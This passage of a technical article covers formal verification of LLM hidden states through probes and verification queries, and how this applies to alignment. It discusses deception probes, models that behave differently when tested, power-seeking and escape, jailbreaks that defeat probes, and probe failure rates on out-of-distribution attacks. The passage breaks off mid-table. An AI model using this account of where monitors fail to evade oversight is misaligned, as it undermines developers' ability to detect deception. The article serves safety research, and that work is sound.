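# Formal verification of internal activations in large language models

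## Statements about hidden states and how they are verified

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and conventional software and have since extended it to neural networks. In that work, they usually prove that a small image classifier will keep its answer for a given picture as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers every such change, whereas testing can check many of them but not all.

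People who work on the safety of large language models would also like theorems about a model's internal activations rather than its output. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether a model is lying or mistaken, since the words may be the same either way. Researchers have therefore trained small classifiers that detect deception, or a request for help with a cyberattack, from a model's internal activations. A developer who relies on such a detector has only test results as evidence that it works. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs about networks, could in principle prove statements such as "This detector never fires on these inputs."

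### Transformers, hidden states and probes

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and after the last layer the network turns them into a score for every possible next token. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, also called an activation vector. Below, h(x) is the hidden state that an input x produces at a chosen layer l and token, and d is the number of entries in it, which is several thousand in large models.

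Each layer first uses attention to move information between tokens. For each token, it computes a score s_j for every token j up to that point, turns the scores into weights exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k), which are positive and sum to 1, and adds the weighted average of the tokens' contributions to the token's vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using a nonlinear function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies weights by contributions, and both depend on the input.

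A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what the intermediate layers of a network contain. The researcher collects hidden states h for examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one label and low for the other. The deception probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) include a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression on the hidden state at one layer and one token, and larger probes that combine many layers and tokens.

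A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyber-offensive prompts, and this work informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini models. The simplest design averages w·h over all tokens of the prompt, adds b, passes the result through the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and flags the prompt if the outcome exceeds a threshold τ. Since σ always rises with s, the condition σ(s) > τ is the same as s > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For example, a threshold of 0.9 on the probability is a threshold of about 2.2 on the raw score. A verifier can therefore ignore the logistic function and check a hidden-state predicate, a true-or-false condition on hidden states, of the form "the score is at most c". A flat boundary divides the d-dimensional space of hidden states in two, and the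 predicate holds on one side of it.

Kramár and colleagues also use a more complex kind of probe, the attention probe, which weights the tokens by exponentials of quantities that depend on the hidden states, much as a transformer's own attention does. The threshold works in the same way, but the boundary it defines is not flat.

### The form of a verification query

A verification query consists of an input condition, a network, and an output condition that describes a violation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem as deciding whether any input x satisfies the input condition while the network's output y satisfies the unsafe output condition. The inputs that satisfy the input condition make up the input region. For an image classifier, the region might be every image within 1/255 of a given one at each pixel, and the violation might be that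 a wrong label gets the highest score.

The query is therefore the negation of the property to be proved. To prove that "for every x in the region, the score is at most c", a user asks the verifier whether some x in the region has a score above c. If no such x exists, the query is *unsatisfiable* and the property is proved. If the verifier finds one, the query is *satisfiable* and that x is a counterexample. Newcomers will probably mix up the two terms at first, because "unsatisfiable" sounds like bad news. The convention is used throughout the field, including in the rules of its annual contest, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on. A verifier may also run out of time or stop without a result, which leaves the property undecided.

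Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but an unsatisfiable result depends on the whole verifier being correct, unless the verifier also writes out a proof that a second program can check. When tools in the competition disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample works. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for unsatisfiable results as a longer-term goal.

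The proved statement, together with its region and the assumptions behind it, is a certificate. A certificate covers nothing outside the region.

### Asking about a hidden layer

The same scheme can also check statements about the hidden state at layer l. Replacing every later layer with the probe gives a shorter network that takes the same input and returns a single number, P(x) = w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the hidden state. Whether any x in the region gives P(x) > c is then an ordinary output query about this network. For a condition on several tokens, such as "the probe fires at none of them", the network returns one number per token, and the condition is violated if at least one of them exceeds c.

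The cut saves work because the verifier only has to analyze the layers up to the probe, which is half of them for a probe halfway up the model. It saves less for some of the better probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues take hidden states from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, so a query about a probe that uses all six has to include nearly the whole network. The cut is exact for a text that somebody supplies in full. When the model writes the text itself, the upper layers choose each token, which then becomes part of the input for the next. A claim about the model's own replies must therefore either keep the upper layers or cover every reply the model might give.

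Verification researchers have added components to networks in this way for years, mostly to get around the limits of their query language. Two competition benchmarks involve larger changes than attaching a linear probe. In one, the network predicts solutions to a power-flow problem in an electricity grid. The property involves sines and cosines, which the query language lacked, so the benchmark's designers added a second component to the network that calculates the violation, and the verifier only has to compare its outputs with fixed limits. In the other, the network is a controller for taxiing aircraft. The condition relates the network's input to its output, so the designers routed the input around the network to the output and added a linear layer.

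Hadad and colleagues apply the same technique to a question that sounds much less like an output query. They ask whether a circuit, a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour, matches the whole network over a continuous region. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and check whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. An existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, could then answer the question for vision models without any new theory of circuits.

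A condition on a hidden layer can also be the premise of the statement being verified. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for rules of the form "if the neurons at layer l satisfy this pattern, the network outputs label c". The tool learns candidate patterns from data and passes them to Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, as lower and upper bounds on that layer's variables. For every other label, it uses a Marabou query to check whether that label could score higher than c, and the rule is proved if all the queries are unsatisfiable. Earlier, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used hidden-layer patterns to speed up proofs that A implies B, by proving that A implies the pattern and that the pattern implies B. It tested this on three properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Direct proofs of two of them took about half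 an hour and five hours, and the third was unfinished after twelve hours.

### Naming a hidden layer in VNN-LIB 2.0

Most verifiers take the network as a file in the common ONNX format and the query as a separate file in the VNN-LIB language. A VNN-LIB 1.0 query could mention only the input and output of a single network, so attaching the probe was the only way to ask about a hidden state. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a successor in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out its syntax and meaning in May 2026. A query now begins with the version number, then declares one or more networks, and ends with a list of assertions. Within a network declaration, the keyword "declare-hidden" introduces a variable for an intermediate result. The declaration specifies the variable's name, numeric type (networks run in finite-precision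 arithmetic, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers) and shape, along with the name of the corresponding tensor, or array of numbers, in the model file.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, the model's vectors have 4,096 entries, and a query concerns a deception probe at layer 16. The query declares a network with a 20 by 4,096 input X, a hidden tensor Z of the same shape that refers to the output of layer 16, and an output Y. It asserts that every entry of X is within 0.01 of its value for the actual prompt, and that the dot product of the last row of Z with the probe's weights, plus the bias b, is greater than the threshold c. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the probe's score is at most c for every X within those bounds. The grammar requires the query to declare Y, even though no assertion uses it.

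The language supports "and", "or", comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. These can express a linear probe or any combination of linear probes, but not the exponentials in an attention probe, so an attention probe would still have to be attached to the network. Roy and colleagues object to the old practice of merging several models into one file before verification, because the file being verified is then no longer the file in use. Attaching a probe to a truncated model has the same drawback. When the language can express the probe, naming the layer with "declare-hidden" avoids this problem.

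The language standard allows hidden-layer declarations, but verifiers are free to reject them and need only report which features they support. A public registry, the *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, collects these reports. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version in the new language, and tools used the old version when the new one contained something they didn't support. Four more benchmarks existed only in the new language. Judging by their names, they involve nonlinear conditions, pairs of related networks, monotonicity and several kinds of input at once, but not hidden layers. For now, attaching the probe is therefore the safer way to get a result.

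### Soundness and completeness in a two-neuron example

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles the question. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. Let the inputs x1 and x2 each range over the interval from −1 to 1, and let the hidden state have two entries:

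h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

The probe's score is h1 + h2, and the property to prove is that the score never exceeds c.

The crudest method tracks an interval for each quantity. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and the score is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose, because h1 and h2 can't both reach 2 at once: h1 reaches it only when x2 is 1, and h2 only when x2 is −1. The method misses this because separate intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x2.

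A linear relaxation keeps that fact. A relaxation replaces a nonlinear operation by simpler bounds that enclose it. When z lies between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. (For general limits l < 0 < u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) Applying this to both neurons gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

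The x2 terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. Both calculations use bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's values layer by layer.

Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, and the network is linear once we fix which of these each ReLU does. If both pass their inputs through, the score is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only the first does, the score is x1 + x2, and if only the second does, it is x1 − x2; both are at most 2. If neither does, the score is 0. The maximum is therefore 2, attained for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

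Each method can prove the property only for thresholds at or above its own bound:

| Method | Upper bound on the score | Thresholds it can prove | Result for c = 2.5 | Result for c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | c ≥ 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | c ≥ 3 | unknown | unknown |
| Case-splitting | 2 (exact) | c ≥ 2 | proved | counterexample (1, 0) |

All three methods are sound, since none can return "proved" for a threshold below 2. Only case-splitting is complete. The other two give upper bounds of 3 and 4, so they can neither prove the property at c = 2.5, where it is true, nor disprove it at c = 1.5, where it is false.

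For a complete method, the number of cases can double with every additional ReLU. Branch and bound reduces this number by computing a bound for each case and splitting further only where the bound is too weak. Here it needs three cases instead of four. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and the relaxation of h2 alone gives at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this half of the problem needs no further split. The half with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 still has a relaxed bound of 3 and must be split again on h2. In networks with thousands of neurons, avoiding unnecessary splits determines whether the method finishes.

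The example also shows why random testing cannot replace a proof. The score reaches 2 only along the edge of the square where x1 = 1, so a program that tries a million random points will almost certainly find a maximum slightly below 2. It would be wrong to report that maximum as a proved limit. SobolBox, an entrant in the competition, works roughly this way, but it also searches for the highest and lowest outputs. Its developer acknowledges that its "unsatisfiable" results are unsound.

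*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) says that giving up completeness lets a verifier find proofs much faster, because it works with a looser approximation of what the network can do. The 2026 competition gives some idea of how many proofs this sacrifices. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 1,982. The gap overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and recorded results on fewer benchmarks. The competition penalizes unsoundness much more than incompleteness. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

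### What a certificate needs in order to bear on alignment

A proof about h1 + h2 establishes only a fact about arithmetic. Five conditions must all hold for a proof about a language model's hidden states to show anything about the model's safety.

1. The property is expressible. Someone has to turn "the model is not deceiving the user" into a condition on hidden states that a query can contain, such as a limit on a probe's score.

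2. The predicate tracks the property. The theorem concerns the weights w and the threshold c, whatever name the probe carries. If the model can lie while the score stays low, the theorem remains true and the user is still deceived.

3. The region covers the inputs that matter. It is easy to obtain a proof by shrinking the region. When Prophecy cannot prove a rule over the full set of values it started with, it narrows the limits step by step until they contain a single known example, at which point success is guaranteed and the certificate covers one input.

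4. A sound method succeeds at the model's size. In the two-neuron network the loosest bound was twice the true maximum. Looseness can build up from layer to layer, and a bound far above c proves nothing even when the property is true.

5. The proof applies to the running model. The verifier analyses a file, often as if the computer calculated with exact real numbers, and the model that answers users has to match that description closely enough for the theorem to carry over.

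## Which alignment properties can be written as hidden-state predicates

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states properties in the form "for any input x, the network produces an output that ...". Such properties describe only the network's output. Attaching a probe or naming a hidden layer lets a property describe hidden states too, but the property must still have a logical form that a verification query can express. Whether it does depends mostly on its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there exists".

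Users cannot write quantifiers inside a VNN-LIB query. Roy and colleagues define a query as the question of whether there exists an assignment of inputs that makes all the assertions true, so a single implicit "there exists" applies to the whole query. Since the user describes a violation, the property being proved begins with one "for every" over the inputs, followed by a condition that anyone could check by running the network on those inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses a similar language, linear real arithmetic, which combines linear expressions with logical connectives.

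### Thresholds, implications and comparisons of two runs

The simplest candidate is a limit on a probe's score over a region R:

for every x in R: w·h(x) + b ≤ c.

If R surrounds a harmless prompt, the formula with "≤ c" means that a deception probe raises no false alarm in R. If R instead covers known deceptive contexts, the formula with "> c" means that the probe misses none of them. A developer needs both kinds of certificate, because a probe that never fires satisfies the first formula everywhere. The probe need not be linear. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a quantifier-free language in which trained networks serve as predicates, and a probe is a small trained network.

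An implication links the hidden state to the output. Let F be a set of forbidden tokens, such as those that open a command to delete files, and let the probe be a monitor that should catch such commands:

for every x in R: if a token in F ranks first, then w·h(x) + b > c.

A violation is an input for which some forbidden token scores at least as high as every other token and the monitor does not flag it. Because the vocabulary is finite, the user can write out every comparison and keep the query quantifier-free. With 20 forbidden tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the query contains about two million comparisons. It also has to include the upper layers, which determine the ranking.

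The same property can also be stated as "if the monitor does not fire, no forbidden token ranks first". This version has the same form as the rules that Gopinath and colleagues extract with Prophecy. The patterns in those rules originally recorded which neurons were on or off, and later versions allow a separate threshold for each neuron. A monitor's pattern is instead a single inequality over a weighted sum of all the neurons. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives an image-classifier example that goes from output to concept: if the network predicts "truck", then the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears".

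An implication is vacuously true if its premise is never met. If no input in R puts a forbidden token first, the property therefore holds for any monitor, even a broken one. The user can check for this with a second query that searches R for an input that does put a forbidden token first. If the verifier finds one, the property constrains the monitor on at least one input.

Some properties compare two runs of the model. To express "the hidden state barely changes when a marker of being tested appears", let x′ be the prompt x with the marker substituted for some neutral words:

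for every x in R and every coordinate i: |h_i(x) − h_i(x′)| ≤ δ.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains that a counterexample to a property that compares two runs is a pair of runs, and that the standard way to verify such a property is self-composition. The verifier treats two copies of the network as one larger network that maps (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)), so it can check the comparison as an ordinary query. The combined network is twice the size, which makes verification harder. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that in 2017 researchers found one such property, global robustness, infeasible to check with the verifiers they had. It has since become feasible for some networks.

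VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare two networks as equal, so that a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy in the other. Both copies must then take inputs of the same shape. Adding a marker such as "This is a test" would make the prompt longer, so the user has to substitute it for neutral words with the same number of tokens, such as "This is a memo".

A small δ also limits how far any linear probe can move, since

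|w·h(x) − w·h(x′)| ≤ δ·(|w_1| + … + |w_d|).

For 4,096 weights of average size 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the score changes by at most about 0.8. But the condition on the whole hidden state is probably too strict to be worth proving. A model that can repeat the last sentence of its prompt must hold some trace of whether that sentence contained "memo" or "test", which is harmless. It makes more sense to compare one probe's score or the model's chosen action across the two runs.

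### Claims about a whole reply

The claim that a probe stays quiet throughout a reply of n tokens is

for every x in R and every i from 1 to n: w·h(x, t_1, …, t_(i−1)) + b ≤ c,

where t_i is the token the model picks after reading x, t_1, …, t_(i−1). A query for this claim needs one copy of the network per token. Between the copies it also needs a description of how the model picks. If the model always takes the top-ranked token, comparisons are enough: for each token v, if v ranks first in one copy, the next copy receives v's vector as input. If the model samples at random, the user can insert a component that turns scores and a random number into a token, and treat the random number as one more input.

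This works for any fixed n, though the query grows with every token. It does not work for replies of arbitrary length, because no finite number of copies would be enough. A model's context window limits the length in practice, but this helps little because the query could still need many thousands of copies. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) addresses a related difficulty with networks of unbounded depth by adding recursion to the query language, but it leaves transformers to future work.

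Random sampling also makes "never" a strict standard. The model gives every token a positive probability, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of a forbidden word refutes the claim. People usually want to know how likely a bad reply is, which requires adding up probabilities over many replies, and a VNN-LIB query cannot do that.

Bounded model checking explores the states a system can reach within a fixed number of steps. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to generated text with a tool called LLMChecker. The user supplies a starting text, a maximum number of new tokens, and a function that labels each text with an integer, such as the number of male terms minus the number of female terms. Each possible text is a state. At each step the tool keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold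 α, or until it has k of them, and it merges all the others into one dead-end state. A conventional model checker, Storm, then computes the probability of reaching a state with a given label.

Mistral-7B produced about 255,000 states for the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens. Building and checking them took over thirteen hours. The computed probability that the text would lean male at some point was 3.65%.

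That number is exact only for the texts the tool kept. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the rest lies in branches the tool did not examine. The true probability could therefore be anywhere from 3.65% to roughly 70%. For the same reason, the zeros that Gross and colleagues report for some other models do not prove that the event is impossible. *BEAVER* (2025) accounts for the unexplored part by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a reply satisfies a constraint. Both bounds are sound from the start, and each expansion of the tree of possible replies can only bring them closer. Replies that begin with different n-token prefixes exclude each other, so fewer than 1/ε prefixes of any given length can have a probability above ε, which keeps the tree smaller than one might expect.

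Neither tool checks hidden states, but adding this would require few changes. LLMChecker already runs the model on every text it keeps, so it could label each text with a probe's score, rounded to an integer, instead of a word count. A more serious limitation is that the calculation starts from a single prompt rather than a region. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave a much higher probability of male-leaning text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock", so a result for one wording does not carry over to its synonyms.

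### Claims about every possible read-out

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's hidden states contain no usable information about whether it is being tested. A certificate for one probe is not enough, since another probe might succeed. The claim has to cover all of them:

for every probe (w, b) there exists an x in R on which the probe is wrong.

This property requires that for every probe (w, b) there exists an x in R on which the probe is wrong. A violation would be a probe that is right on every x in R, which a quantifier-free query cannot describe. Declaring w and b as extra inputs doesn't help, because the verifier would return one probe and one input on which it happens to be right. If R is a finite list of texts, however, "every x" becomes a list of inequalities in w and b, and a standard linear program can determine whether a perfect probe exists. *Query languages for neural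 networks* (2024) considers first-order logic over the real numbers, which allows mixed quantifiers and can be evaluated for some networks, including those built from ReLUs. This logic does not cover the exponentials in attention.

Being wrong once is also a low bar. A more useful claim is that no probe does better than guessing on average, and for linear probes there is a theorem about exactly this. It comes from work on concept erasure, which edits hidden states so that a chosen property becomes unreadable. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the hidden states have the same mean in every class. (Convex losses include the logistic loss with which researchers usually fit probes.)

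One direction takes a few lines. Let z be the class, m_z the mean hidden state in class z, and m the overall mean. For a convex loss L, Jensen's inequality says that averaging the predictions within a class cannot raise the expected loss, so

E[L(w·h + b, z)] ≥ E[L(w·m_z + b, z)].

If all the class means equal m, the right-hand side is E[L(w·m + b, z)]. Since w·m + b is the same for every input, this is the loss of a constant guess, so the probe does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, suppose a constant guess is optimal under the cross-entropy loss. Then a small change in w away from zero cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to w is zero at w = 0. With two classes, that derivative is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

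An infinite family of probes thus comes down to one equation between averages. The theorem also shows how to make the claim true by editing the model:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m).

The matrix W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled states vary with the class, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, there is only one such direction. Of all affine edits that equalize the class means, this edit changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance.

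Belrose and colleagues apply the edit before every layer in turn, because each edit alters what later layers receive. Erasing part-of-speech information in this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the erased information. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of being tested would have to find out what else the edit removed.

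The theorem is weaker than "no linear probe can recover the property." This matters for verification because hidden-state predicates are thresholds, and equal class means don't rule out a useful threshold. Suppose a hidden state h has a single entry, which is −1 or 1 for honest answers and −3 or 3 for deceptive ones, with all four values equally likely. Both classes have mean zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet the rule "deceptive if h > 2" is right in three cases out of four, and the nonlinear rule "deceptive if |h| > 2" is always right.

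The means are also averages over a particular distribution of inputs. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that LEACE users estimate these means from a sample, so the guarantee holds on that sample but not necessarily on new data. It can also hold overall and fail within subgroups. They erased the presence of a chest tube from the representations of chest X-rays that hospitals might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using the erased representations did worse overall at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. They prove that whenever the property and the task are statistically associated, no edit can equalize the means both overall and within each task group and still leave a linear signal for the task. A language model might similarly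 have no linear trace of deception across mixed prompts but a clear one among coding prompts.

The prospects for hiding a property from nonlinear probes look poor. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the hidden state could still contain the property in an encrypted form that no feasible probe would find.

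### Four properties from the alignment literature

A verifier can check the implication that if a probe for harmful requests fires, a refusal token ranks first. But a model may open with "I can't" and then help anyway, so the full refusal property is a claim about the whole reply. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treats instructions as logical rules, such as one that tells the model to deny requests about building bombs. A model that follows them correctly keeps the facts it has, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and derives nothing else. Jailbreaks can make it forget a fact, suppress a rule or accept an invented conclusion. Xue trained linear probes to recover the model's current set of facts from its hidden states. Under attack, the probes tended to recover the set that the attacker was trying to inject. A refusal property whose premise is "the probe detects a harmful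 request" may therefore fail to apply during a jailbreak.

If deception means asserting something the model represents as false, it can be specified without referring to the outside world. Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether the tests passed. The property is that if "Yes" ranks first, a truth probe for "the tests passed" scores above a threshold c. An honest mistake correctly satisfies this property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a similar specification, that a system never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, and notes that verifying it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs. The next section covers how well probes do this. For longer answers, someone must also define which claims a free-form text makes. An answer containing only true statements can also mislead, and the property would not catch it.

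Whether a model behaves differently when tested can be expressed as a comparison of two runs, one on a prompt with markers of a test and one on the same prompt without them. Verification may offer more over testing for this property than for any other because, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, experiments have trouble ruling out a system that recognizes the test environment and behaves well only there. A two-run certificate covers both versions of the prompt, so a model that behaved well only during tests would violate it, but the certificate applies only to the markers someone thought to include. To cover every cue at once, a developer could try to show that no read-out can distinguish tests from real use, but this approach has all the difficulties of concept erasure.

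Of these properties, power-seeking is the hardest to write as a hidden-state predicate. A developer can set a threshold on a probe trained to detect plans for gaining control, but power-seeking depends on the effects of the model's actions. Renting a server may be routine in one setting and the start of an escape in another, and the hidden state may be much the same in both.

| Property | Statement a query could contain | Logical form | What the statement misses |
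|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | If the harmful-request probe fires, a refusal token ranks first | Implication; a whole-reply claim if the rest of the answer counts | Requests the probe does not recognize |
| Deception | If the model answers "Yes", the truth probe scores above c | Implication; a whole-reply claim for longer answers | Misleading answers made of true statements |
| Behaving differently when tested | Swapping neutral words for a test marker leaves the chosen action unchanged | Comparison of two runs | Cues that nobody listed |
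| Seeking power | A probe for plans to gain control stays below c | Threshold, as a stand-in for a claim about outcomes | What the model's actions cause |

### Properties that depend on the outside world

A proof about activations contains no assumptions about the world, so it holds whatever the world is like, but it cannot by itself establish that nobody gets hurt. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson made a more general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the most serious AI threats involve physical and social systems for which nobody has a complete set of rules.

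Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Proofs about biology are harder still. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation may be even harder, since a chatbot's developer cannot know in advance who will read an answer or where they will repost it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also dismisses proofs about DNA, because researchers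 still don't know what much of human RNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications about inputs and outputs are often not enough. They propose adding a separate world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and verifying claims about outcomes relative to that model. The possible world models they describe range from an unexplained learned simulator, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

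Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound falls to 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weak, because an attacker only needs to predict the course of one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for every plan the system might choose. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others examine them.

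The proposal already works in small, closed environments. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool for checking how a language model acts in simple simulated tasks, such as driving a taxi without running out of fuel, or crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares where the player slips sideways about two times out of three. The tool describes each situation to the language model in words, reads the action it chooses, and follows that action to every situation that could result. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of failure. The method requires a finite, fully specified environment and a language model that acts without memory and always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

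The main disagreement is about how far this extends. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Omohundro has in mind infrastructure, namely software without security holes and hardware that provably does not leak its keys. One commenter accepts that a program can come with a proof of its own behaviour, but asks how anyone could prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Such a proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world might be vulnerable. Another commenter objects that Dickson attacks much broader claims than those in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain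 listed pathogens. Checking a list is far easier than simulating a body, but it gives no protection against unlisted pathogens.

A hidden-state certificate could still be one part of an argument about outcomes. Suppose a verifier proves that the model takes no action from a set A on any input in R. Suppose a world model also implies that, as long as the model avoids A, it will only receive inputs in R and the chance of serious harm will stay below p. Together, these two results bound the risk. Both are feasible for a taxi on a grid, but nobody has a world model that could establish the second for an agent with internet access, and a proof about the network's activations would not replace it.

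## Whether a predicate picks out the property it is named for

Suppose a verifier has proved that a deception probe's score stays at or below c for every input in a region R. A developer who wants to conclude that the model deceives nobody on those inputs needs one more premise:

1. For every x in R, the probe's score is at most c.
2. For every x in R on which the model is deceiving the user, the probe's score is above c.
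3. So there is no x in R on which the model is deceiving the user.

The argument is valid, and the verifier proves statement 1. Nobody has proved statement 2, which links the score to deception. A proof would need a mathematical definition of deception, and anyone with a definition that could be written into a query could give it directly to the verifier, without using the probe.

Researchers instead use labelled examples to support the link between a predicate and the property it is named for. These labels are also indirect, because nobody can observe whether a model means to mislead. Researchers usually tell the model to lie or give it an incentive to lie, then label its answers accordingly. Even a perfect test result can't establish the link, which requires a miss rate of zero within R. If a probe catches all of 3,000 deceptive answers, its miss rate on deceptive answers from the same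 source is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

Settling for a probability doesn't help much when R is small. Let p be the share of all inputs on which the model is deceptive, and ε the share of those that the probe misses. Inputs that are both deceptive and missed then make up a fraction εp of all inputs. The certificate shows that the probe is quiet throughout R, so every deceptive input in R is a miss. Therefore

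P(deceptive | x in R) ≤ εp / P(R).

If ε and p are both 1%, the right-hand side is 0.0001/P(R). This is below 1 only if R contains more than one in 10,000 of the inputs the model receives. A region around a single prompt contains far fewer, so the model could be deceptive on every input in it without noticeably changing the probe's measured accuracy.

### How often safety probes are wrong

Probes for harmful content do fairly well on standard benchmarks. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the final-layer hidden states of LLaMA-3.1-8B and report F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. An F1 score of 83% means that misses and false alarms together number about 41 for every 100 harmful texts the probe correctly flags. They conclude that hidden states contain safety information in linearly separable form. But their probes have 12.6 million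 parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of this model's hidden states would have about 4,000, so the scores alone don't show that a linear predicate would do as well.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes that detect unsafe replies, trained on open models including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The best probe had an average F1 of 0.873, and most probes on models above 4 billion parameters came close. False alarms on harmless replies were rare, at 0.01% for the best probe. This is good evidence that the training method carries over from one model family to another. Each model still needs its own probe weights, so a certificate for one model's probe doesn't cover another's. The scores may also be similar partly because the probes shared test sets, since inconsistent labels would limit every probe to roughly the same maximum score.

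Probes perform much worse on data unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on three kinds of attack absent from the training data: requests buried in very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table compares two linear probes, the attention probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to classify the prompt.

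| Test data | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
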